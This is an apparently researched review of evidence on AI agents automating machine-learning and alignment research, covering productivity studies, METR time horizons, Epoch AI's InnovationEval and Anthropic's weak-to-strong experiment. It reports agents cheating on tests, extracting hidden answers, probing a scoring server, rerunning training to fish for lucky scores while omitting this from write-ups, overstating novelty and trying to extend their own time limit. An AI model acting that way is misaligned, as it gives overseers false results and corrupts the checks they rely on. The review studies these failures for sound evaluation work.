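*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar decline in human review in another large collection of pull requests. In 2024 and later, people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. For the heaviest users of automation, whom the study calls fleet operators, the share of changes that people reviewed fell from about half to under 30%. People also wrote fewer review comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, including those that showed no sign of AI.

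*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review article, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. These figures are second-hand, and the article misreports at least one study. It says METR's second trial left the estimate for the original programmers "essentially unchanged", when the estimate had gone from 19% more time with AI to 18% less.

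### Scientists who use AI

Outside programming, the largest studies use publication records. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., *Nature*, 2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and their papers received more citations. But the range of topics scientists studied shrank by almost 5%.

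AI probably didn't cause all of the threefold difference. Scientists with more money, more data and bigger teams are more likely to use AI and would publish more even without it, much like the early adopters at the software company. The study also covers decades of older machine learning, such as programs that classify images, so it is only weak evidence about research agents.

For alignment, the narrowing of topics matters more than the number of papers. AI is most useful where data are plentiful, which gives scientists a reason to choose those topics. Agents could similarly draw alignment researchers toward questions that already have a good test, by making those questions easy to study. Individual researchers would publish more, but few might study how models behave when nothing in their input suggests they are being monitored.

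One of the most quoted results on AI in science is unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by a doctoral student at MIT, described a company that had randomly given teams of materials scientists access to an AI tool. The scientists with access supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Prominent economists praised the paper. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

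As described, this was a stronger design than any of the observational studies, with more than a thousand scientists and random assignment at a real company. But random assignment only protects against unfair comparisons, not untrustworthy data, and outsiders had no way to check data from a company that the paper didn't name. Researchers often have to keep a company anonymous to get access, as He and colleagues did. That makes public datasets like METR's more valuable, because outsiders such as TFD can download them and rerun the analysis.

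### What staff at AI companies report

The people whose speed-up matters most for the pace of AI work are employees of AI companies, and most of what we know about their speed-up comes from asking them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said that heavy users among its staff reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean of over 3x, according to a post quoted by wunan on LessWrong. The gap between the mean and the median suggests that a few people gave very high answers, and the survey had fewer than 20 respondents. Kwa notes that the median in Anthropic's own survey was 4x by March 2026.

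Anthropic has also used such surveys as evidence of safety. Its February 2026 risk report relied partly on what staff said about using Opus 4.6 to argue that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In an outside review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions had framing problems. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

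We can compare the median of 4 with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. Overall progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that making researchers *u* times as productive makes overall progress *u*^0.55 times as fast. With *u* = 4, that gives 2.1, more than a doubling. If the rule is about right, either the staff overestimated their speed-up or the company underestimated how much AI had sped up its overall progress.

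The staff probably did overestimate, perhaps because they were thinking of speed rather than value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked separately about speed and about the value of the work. The median answer was 3 for speed and ranged from 1.4 to 2 for value, depending on the question's wording.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people answered 10 or higher on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the programmers in its first trial were, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may be better judges or may be overcorrecting.

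The sample wasn't representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Looking back, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's trial measured a slowdown around the same time, although it involved different people and a narrower kind of work.

Surveys like this are more useful for tracking change over time than for measuring absolute levels. If the same people answer the same questions every six months, a constant tendency to exaggerate largely cancels out when their answers are compared. METR also suggests asking managers, who may see more clearly what a team has delivered.

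An outsider with access to internal data can provide even better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work inside the company. Its main result, as summarized in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

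This estimate is more solid than a staff survey because it is based on the models' capabilities rather than on how productive their developers feel. But it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the argument, though its past criticism of Anthropic is some reason to do so.

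### More code than finished software

The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

If activity rises to 2.8 times its old level and releases rise to 1.3 times theirs, activity per release more than doubles. Some of the extra work may have made the releases bigger or better. The download figures don't rule this out, since people have limited use for new software, however good it is. But some of the extra work was probably longer code for the same job, or projects that nobody finished. Roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified aren't good enough to use, according to METR's *Notas de investigación*, an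 index of its research notes.

We would expect this gap if AI speeds up coding much more than the rest of the job. Releasing software also involves deciding what to build, making the parts work together, and convincing someone that the result is reliable. An alignment study involves even more of this kind of work. If AI let the flattery team try 500 variations instead of 50, every measure of activity would rise tenfold, but the team would still reach only one conclusion about the chatbot's honesty.

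METR's pilot design could measure this directly. Researchers could randomly assign alignment teams an older or newer model and give them all the same problem, with an answer that is known but unpublished. They would record how quickly each team raised its score, how well its method did on a held-out test, and how many of its explanations were right. If the teams with the newer model raised their scores twice as fast but explained their results no better, the newer model would have sped up the experiments without improving the conclusions.

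## Tests of AI agents doing machine-learning research alone

METR's pilot did not show how much the models would have achieved by themselves. In other tests, an agent works alone on a research problem with a deadline and some GPUs (the chips that do most of the calculation in machine learning), and somebody scores the result. Machine learning is the science closest to experimental alignment work. A team that wants its chatbot to flatter users less also trains models, tests them and tries to explain the scores, so agents that struggle with these tests will probably struggle with that work too.

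Agents do best when they can score their own attempts. In *TasteVal*, for example, the best model matched expert scores with less than half the computing power. Newer benchmarks cover more of the research process. *InnovatorBench* has 20 tasks from language-model research, such as filtering training data and designing the reward a model learns from. In Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), a set of 25 research challenges, agents have 12 hours and must devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the target.

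GDPx is one of the few benchmarks to include alignment. Its 206 tasks also cover fields such as chip design, law and AI self-improvement. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. These scores are averages over all the fields, so they are weak evidence about alignment. Kan and colleagues also found that the companies' safety filters sometimes block alignment tasks, as they do in biology and cybersecurity. Capabilities researchers rarely have this problem, but a request to train a deceptive model for an alignment experiment probably looks much like a request to do harm.

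### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The standard method assumes that, on a task that takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

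1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of ten hours and a *β* of 0.86, a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks. The hours are how long a person would need. The model itself may finish much sooner.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR now tests models on much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at judgment than at coding.

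Two of the new tasks resemble conceptual alignment work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have improved at designing evaluations, however. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were clearly below it. That bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR. No program can grade such work, so each result takes an expert's time and depends on that expert's opinion. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

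Longer software tasks cause problems too, partly because paying people to do them is expensive. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If METR overestimates every human time by 50%, every horizon is 50% too long, but the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would also affect the growth rate.

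Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Cheating has the largest effect on test results. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the secret tests. The model's result depends almost entirely on how METR counts these cheating attempts.

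| Treatment of attempts with cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The usual method of counting cheating as failure makes sense for most purposes, since an agent that cheats hasn't done the work, but it may understate what the model could do if it tried honestly. METR had to rely instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

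### InnovationEval: inventing a training method

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, an agent has to invent a training method that beats a strong existing one. Epoch AI compares the gain with that of a method from a recent paper the model has never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) gives the early answer as "No".

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, worth thousands of dollars, and cut them off from the internet (Owen and Bye, 2026). The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, analyze the results and decide what to try next. The first version of the test used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

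Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of Sol's method that the rules allowed, the figure fell to 15%.

Both agents had also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training and kept the good results. Training involves some chance, so the same method scores a little differently each time. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). It mentioned them only in passing in its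 write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also presented old ideas as new. Owen and Bye learned this by reading the agents' transcripts, which takes up some of the human time that agents are supposed to save.

Agents had trouble implementing the idea as well as coming up with it. By the time Epoch AI finished its report, newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning that it had done so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 didn't match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So a lab can't assume that agents will succeed in carrying out a good idea once people have supplied it.

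The "No" is based on a single target, however. OpenAI's mathematics model made progress on about 9% of the open problems it received. An agent that could invent a good training method 9% of the time would still fail a single test 91% of the time, so one failure can't distinguish it from an agent that never succeeds. Epoch AI also chose SDPO after it was known to work, and most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours wouldn't have found anything as good. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with other papers, which would help with the reliance on a single target. To address the choice of a known success, it could give human researchers the same brief and budget.

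### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI also tests models on jobs its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Graders use the same checklist as for an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with 65% each. If an employee had submitted work like this, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back on every task.

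The missing 35% can include the experiment's main purpose. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In an alignment study, an agent that counted unfinished runs as "no harmful action" would make a model look safer than it was.

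Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six models, including two new ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

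The agents also preferred their own output to better work by people. So having an agent write twenty reports and choose the best may not make up for weak first attempts, since its judgment may have the same faults as its writing.

"None on any task" sounds worse than it is, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have learned to do. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task when Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. The kinds of mistakes models make are more informative. Most occur at the start of a study, when choosing what to do, or at the end, when deciding what the results mean.

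### Agents that write whole papers

In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI tried to automate the whole process of producing a research paper. Its AI Scientist proposed ideas, modified code that people had supplied, ran experiments, wrote papers on the results and had a language model review the papers, at a cost of about $15 each. When one experiment hit its time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of speeding up its code.

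A second version no longer needed the starting programs. In 2025, with the organizers' permission, Sakana AI submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana AI withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and people had chosen which papers to submit. The result was still striking, because the system had depended on human templates a year earlier.

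General-purpose coding agents can now attempt the same job. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* has agents such as OpenAI's Codex choose an idea, plan and run the experiments, and write the paper. An AI reviewer then scores the paper, and a second kind of review also considers the underlying files. The study concludes that nobody should trust the AI reviewer's score on its own. An agent can learn to write a polished paper sooner than it learns to run a sound experiment, and a reviewer who sees only the paper may not notice that the experiment is flawed.

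Human reviewers aren't a reliable measure either. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes blind peer review as overstretched and partly random, and proposes "shadow evaluations" instead. An agent works on the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. They know the problem far better than a conference reviewer, and the agent can't have read the answer. On two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, another leading conference, the agents fell short, and AI as Normal Technology concludes that their gains on easily checked tasks don't yet carry over to open-ended research. Two papers is a very small sample, and authors may favor an approach that resembles their own. But the design would suit alignment research well, because so much of that research can't be scored by a program.

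### Why a model can beat experts and still fail

These results seem to conflict largely because the tests reward different things. Models solve software tasks that would take a person more than a day, but they can't produce a report that Epoch AI would accept.

| Task | What decides the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A score to climb | The best of many attempts | METR's software tasks, with horizons of many hours |
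| A new idea | Whether any attempt goes beyond known methods | InnovationEval, 15% of SDPO's gain |
| A usable report | The weakest part | Epoch AI's own work, no task up to standard |

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of improving a program each time it tries. With fifty independent tries and a reliable score to pick the winner, it will almost certainly succeed (99.5%). Suppose another agent writes ten-part reports and gets each part right 90% of the time. Only about 35% of its reports will be right throughout, so it will look worse than the first agent even though it is far more reliable at each step.

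InnovationEval gave agents a score to improve, but once small changes stopped raising it, the score no longer guided them and they began picking runs that had scored well by chance. A clear measure of success therefore makes a task easier to grade but isn't enough to automate it, at least when the answer is far from anything the agent already knows.

OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside companies. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

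That gap is large, but a measure based on 80% success is very sensitive to requests that no one could fulfill. The model described earlier completes 80% of two-hour tasks. If 15% of what employees ask for is impossible or too vague to do, the model needs to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. By METR's formula, it does so only on tasks of up to 24 minutes, so its measured horizon is five times shorter. If that share is 19%, the horizon is about 32 times shorter, which is nearly the whole gap that Naam found for OpenAI. Nobody has shown that the share is this high, and messy work is surely harder for other reasons too. But we can't infer from the gap alone how much less capable the models are.

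These results are compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. At Anthropic, people can choose the ideas, notice a botched experiment and throw away a bad report. The agents in InnovationEval worked without such people, so the agents' weaknesses determined the results.

### How far computing power limits progress

Researchers need computing power to test new training methods, so extra labor alone can't speed up research indefinitely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally. If computing power stays the same, the speed at which algorithms improve grows with the square root of labor, so researchers must become four times as productive to double that speed and nine times as productive to triple it.

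Models become more capable through both better algorithms and more computing power for training. Cotra therefore estimates that algorithms need to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, which takes four to nine times as much effective labor. Because the easiest ideas are found first, the required multiple of labor at Anthropic may now be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, but this is weak confirmation because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The model's equal weighting of labor and computing power is also a guess. If computing power counted for two thirds instead of half, the same progress would need eight to 27 times the labor.

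The limit is tighter for larger experiments. On H100 chips at 40% of their top speed, InnovationEval's 3,000 GPU-hours come to about 4 × 10²¹ operations. A company that trains a large model with 10²⁶ operations could use the same amount of computation to run more than 20,000 projects of InnovationEval's size. It could test a huge number of ideas at small scale but few at full scale, and some methods that work on small models fail on large ones.

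So far, limited computing power seems to have slowed the acceleration of AI research without stopping it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent progress from speeding up further, though readers can't see much of the evidence. For agents working alone, a shortage of chips isn't the main problem yet. Agents in InnovationEval used part of their budget on reruns that gave them no new information, and Codex's papers were no better when it had more powerful hardware.

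Alignment teams may have more room to grow before they reach this limit, since many of their experiments use small models or short training runs. A thousand agents with InnovationEval's budget would need only about 4% of the compute used in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. But they would compete for chips with their company's capabilities researchers, who can always use more. OpenAI's Superalignment team had this problem.

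## The experiment on weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open alignment problem and scored far higher than two of its researchers had. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the agents small models and one number to raise, so the agents could score their own attempts. The number measures how much a strong model can learn from a teacher that is worse at the task.

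### A weak teacher and a strong student

Companies align today's chatbots largely by having people rate answers and training the model to give the kind they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, the raters may not be able to tell whether it is safe to run.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI's Superalignment team, proposed a way to study this problem with existing models. A small model stands in for the human supervisors and a larger one for the more capable AI. The small model labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers train the large model on those labels. The researchers have the correct answers but use them only for scoring.

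The student might simply learn to copy its teacher, mistakes included. But a large model has usually picked up a lot about the task from its earlier training, so the labels may only need to point it in the right direction. To measure how well this works, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised model − weak teacher).

The fully supervised model is the same large model trained on the right answers, and its accuracy is the ceiling. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 64.6% of the time has a PGR of 4.6/20 = 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has a PGR of 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

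When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks. Training that also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, training on the labels alone usually recovered only about 10%.

Burns and colleagues point out two ways the real problem may be harder. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than today's large models copy a small model's mistakes. Today's models have also read a lot of text by people who could do the tasks they were tested on, and no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability.

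### Nine agents and five days

Wen and colleagues used two open models, a teacher with about half a billion weights and a student with 4 billion. Both are small enough that a training run takes less than two hours. For the main experiment, they chose the task Burns and colleagues had struggled with: picking the better of two chatbot replies.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each worked in a separate sandbox and shared findings and code with the others, posting the findings to a forum. The sandboxes did not contain the right answers. To test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. The agents decided for themselves what to try, when to run a small preliminary experiment and when to commit to full training.

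After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The run cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the authors had earlier spent seven days tuning four methods from previous papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

### How fair the comparison was

The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 is far too big to be luck, but the authors and the agents had different tasks. The authors tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the authors' code for the old ones. If the two authors worked eight-hour days, they also put in only 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

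The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked and keep whatever scored well. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, in effect, "our test set is a validation set", meaning the agents used it to choose methods as well as to measure them. Burns and colleagues had also checked methods against the right answers many times, but they held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks throughout the project.

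They also measured how much one simple kind of peeking helps. Stopping training when the student does best on the right answers raises PGR by about 0.05 on chat preferences and by 0.10 to 0.15 on language tasks. Agents with 800 hours could gain more than this from the test scores. Even so, peeking seems unlikely to explain a difference of 0.74, especially since the best method also did well on math problems that the agents hadn't used to develop it.

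The agents clearly beat a week of competent tuning. We don't know whether they would have beaten two researchers who had spent 800 hours inventing methods with the same scoring server. Anthropic's follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a broader human baseline of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. A company may care more about the price than about who did better, because 800 hours of a skilled researcher's time would cost well over $18,000.

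### A method in two phases

One of the simplest methods the agents found scored 0.68. It relies on the fact that a teacher's confident labels are usually more accurate than its less confident ones.

1. The teacher labels every pair of replies and gives a confidence for each label.
2. The student trains on the more confident half of the pairs, going through them twice.
3. The same student then trains on all the pairs, going through them three times. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the student, is now half of what it was.

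Suppose the teacher labels 70% of pairs correctly in the half where it is more confident, but only 50% in the other half. For a student trained on all the pairs at once, 40% of the labels are wrong. With the two-phase method, the student trains first on the more confident half, where only 30% are wrong. It has already learned a reasonable rule by the time it trains on the other half, and the smaller steps make it harder for bad labels to undo that.

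This is a small change to a method the authors had tuned, which trained only on the confident labels and scored no better than 0.23. Either the second phase helps a great deal, or the authors hadn't found the best settings for the original method. The second possibility would make the human baseline look weaker, but it would also mean the agents were better at finding good settings.

Another, more elaborate method scored 0.93. It shows the student each pair of replies in both orders. If the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, it should give A the same chance when B comes first. The method rewards confident answers that don't depend on the order, and this reward can be computed without the right answers. The method also trains a probe to find a direction inside the student that separates true statements from false ones, and gives more weight to the teacher's labels when they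 match the probe's output.

Wen and colleagues say that many research directions they had expected to fail worked when the agents tried them. They call some of the agents' ideas alien, but could still understand all of them.

### Different starting directions

During the setup, people gave each agent a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets, and this had a large effect on the result. The directions were short and vague. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes one about combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out what a model knows without labels.

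Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without these directions. To see how varied the agents' ideas were, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families, particularly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They made slower progress than the directed agents and ended with a lower score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this score was still almost triple the human baseline, which would be a PGR of a little under 0.7.

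The size of the effect is uncertain because each condition had only one team of nine, but the explanation is plausible. Nine copies of one model have the same habits, so without some push to differ they will tend to come up with the same ideas. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this correlation between agents, but here it occurs when the agents choose methods, a stage where it is fairly easy to see and fix.

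More detailed guidance made results worse. In earlier trials, agents that had to follow a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing did worse than agents with no workflow, because they rushed into full experiments before checking whether an idea made sense. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance also failed. The ideas were again too similar to one another, and many that sounded principled didn't work.

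Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks proposing the directions was the only meaningful role left for people in this research. That seems too strong, because people also chose the problem, built the datasets, decided how to score the results and threw out the entries that involved cheating.

### Mathematics, code and a production model

A method that works on one dataset may not work on others. To check this, Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods to two new tasks, judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct and judging whether a piece of code is correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods.

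| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second choice for the test | not stated separately | 0.75 | below 0 |

The best method did very well on mathematics, and its score on code was still about double the human baseline. The other method made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

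Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the results vanished in production, which is fair, but this was a single attempt with one method.

The method tested on the production data may not have been the best one. Anthropic's summary says it was the most effective, but the technical report names a method that had scored 0.78. This method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from which reply the strong model prefers, and corrects the labels. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't ask for the preferences in the right way, since they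 had the model answer A or B without reasoning first.

In both failures, the method relied on the student already having good judgment, which wasn't available in a usable form in the new setting. If this is typical, agents' methods will often need reworking for each new model. That might be practical if agents do the reworking and the new setting has an equally good score.

Real alignment data may cause further trouble. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several ways of drawing out what a model knows without reliable labels, including the kind of probe used in the agents' 0.93 method. The techniques did worse when something in the text stood out more than its truth, such as a character agreeing with one of the answers. They also had trouble when nearly all the training examples were of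 one kind or when some questions had no definite answer, and none was reliable on any of these three problems.

Canavan and colleagues did not test the agents' method, which also uses a teacher's labels. But a team that wants to detect malicious commands issued by an AI agent will have thousands of harmless examples for every harmful one. A high PGR on choosing between two chatbot replies is weak evidence that a method would work on that task.

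### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues tried to make their tests hard to exploit, but the agents still exploited them in ways that none of the team had predicted.

On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On code, the researchers had mixed solutions from many AI models so that no one model's style would reveal the answer. The agents worked out how to group the solutions by the model that had written them, then found which groups contained more correct ones. They also ran the code against tests to get the answers.

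Running code is a good way to find out whether it works, but it counts as reward hacking here because the experiment is about problems where nobody can run such a test. A high PGR obtained this way doesn't help us understand how to learn from a weak teacher.

Other tricks exploited the scoring server. An agent could change its answer to only one test question and see whether the PGR went up, which revealed the right answer to that question. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. They also trained the same method with many random seeds (the numbers that determine the random parts of training), kept the model that happened to score highest, and used it to train the next one.

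Limiting the number of submissions seems like the obvious solution, but Wen and colleagues found that it worked only at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. Part of the reason is that luck pays off even with few tries, as it did for the agents that reran their training in InnovationEval. If scores again have a standard deviation of one point, and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, keeping the best of many equally good models adds this much:

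| Submissions | Average gain in accuracy | Average gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 0.16 |

Cutting submissions from 1,000 to 100 removes less than a quarter of the lucky gain. (The gain could be larger if the agent keeps building on lucky models, as some did.)

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, so they don't account for the 0.97. Wen and colleagues also used chat preferences for the main experiment because that dataset was harder to hack, and kept mathematics and code for checking transfer. But testing on somewhat different data is not enough to catch these tricks. The shortcuts in mathematics and code also worked on the harder problems they had set aside, since the most common answer tends to be right there too. They therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

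### Whether evaluation is now the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic adds that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research judgment. The experiment partly supports both claims. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, but the agents kept finding new flaws in the tests.

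In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had a similar experience when they asked Claude Opus 4.6 and other agents to improve on the best published models for scientific tasks, such as finding dead trees in images. In a pilot that used the original researchers' code and data as released, agents seriously gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on only a favorable part of the test set.

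For the main study, Zhong and colleagues locked the test data away from the agents and had a separate agent do the scoring and another look for cheating. The auditing agents, which had caught every known case of cheating from the pilot, flagged no runs. At least one agent beat the best published result on each of the 20 benchmarks. So a well-designed evaluation can prevent a lot of gaming, but it takes work. Zhong and colleagues had to reproduce each published result and have two people check every task, and only 10 of 497 candidates from one conference were suitable.

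However, better evaluation didn't make the agents more inventive. Almost all the gains came from routine engineering, such as adjusting the learning rate or using a larger model. With the evaluation unchanged, prompts that helped agents develop ideas and manage their experiments roughly doubled the average improvement, from 10.4% to 20.1% for Opus. Evaluation is therefore probably not the only thing holding agents back.

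Open-ended questions are harder still. The agents that fell short in the shadow evaluations of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had six days for each paper. They did all the engineering without help, but they dropped promising ideas after trying them on tiny or artificial datasets. AI reviewers gave them a fairly good list of flaws, including many that the human experts later raised, but the agents didn't know how to fix them and mostly added caveats. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

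The bottleneck has therefore probably moved to evaluation, but only for problems that can be scored reliably. How much of alignment research this covers depends on how many good scores people can devise, and Bowkis and colleagues count measuring what one cares about among the hard-to-supervise tasks. People invented PGR, but if agents start inventing such measures, an unnoticed flaw in one will affect every method that other agents tune against it.

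Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a method that worked across many fields could be used to train agents on fuzzy tasks, including judging research. But calculating PGR requires the right answers, and nobody has them for the tasks where people most need such a method. A lab would have to pick a method using tasks with known answers and hope that it also works on the others. The agents' methods carried over to new tasks only some of the time.

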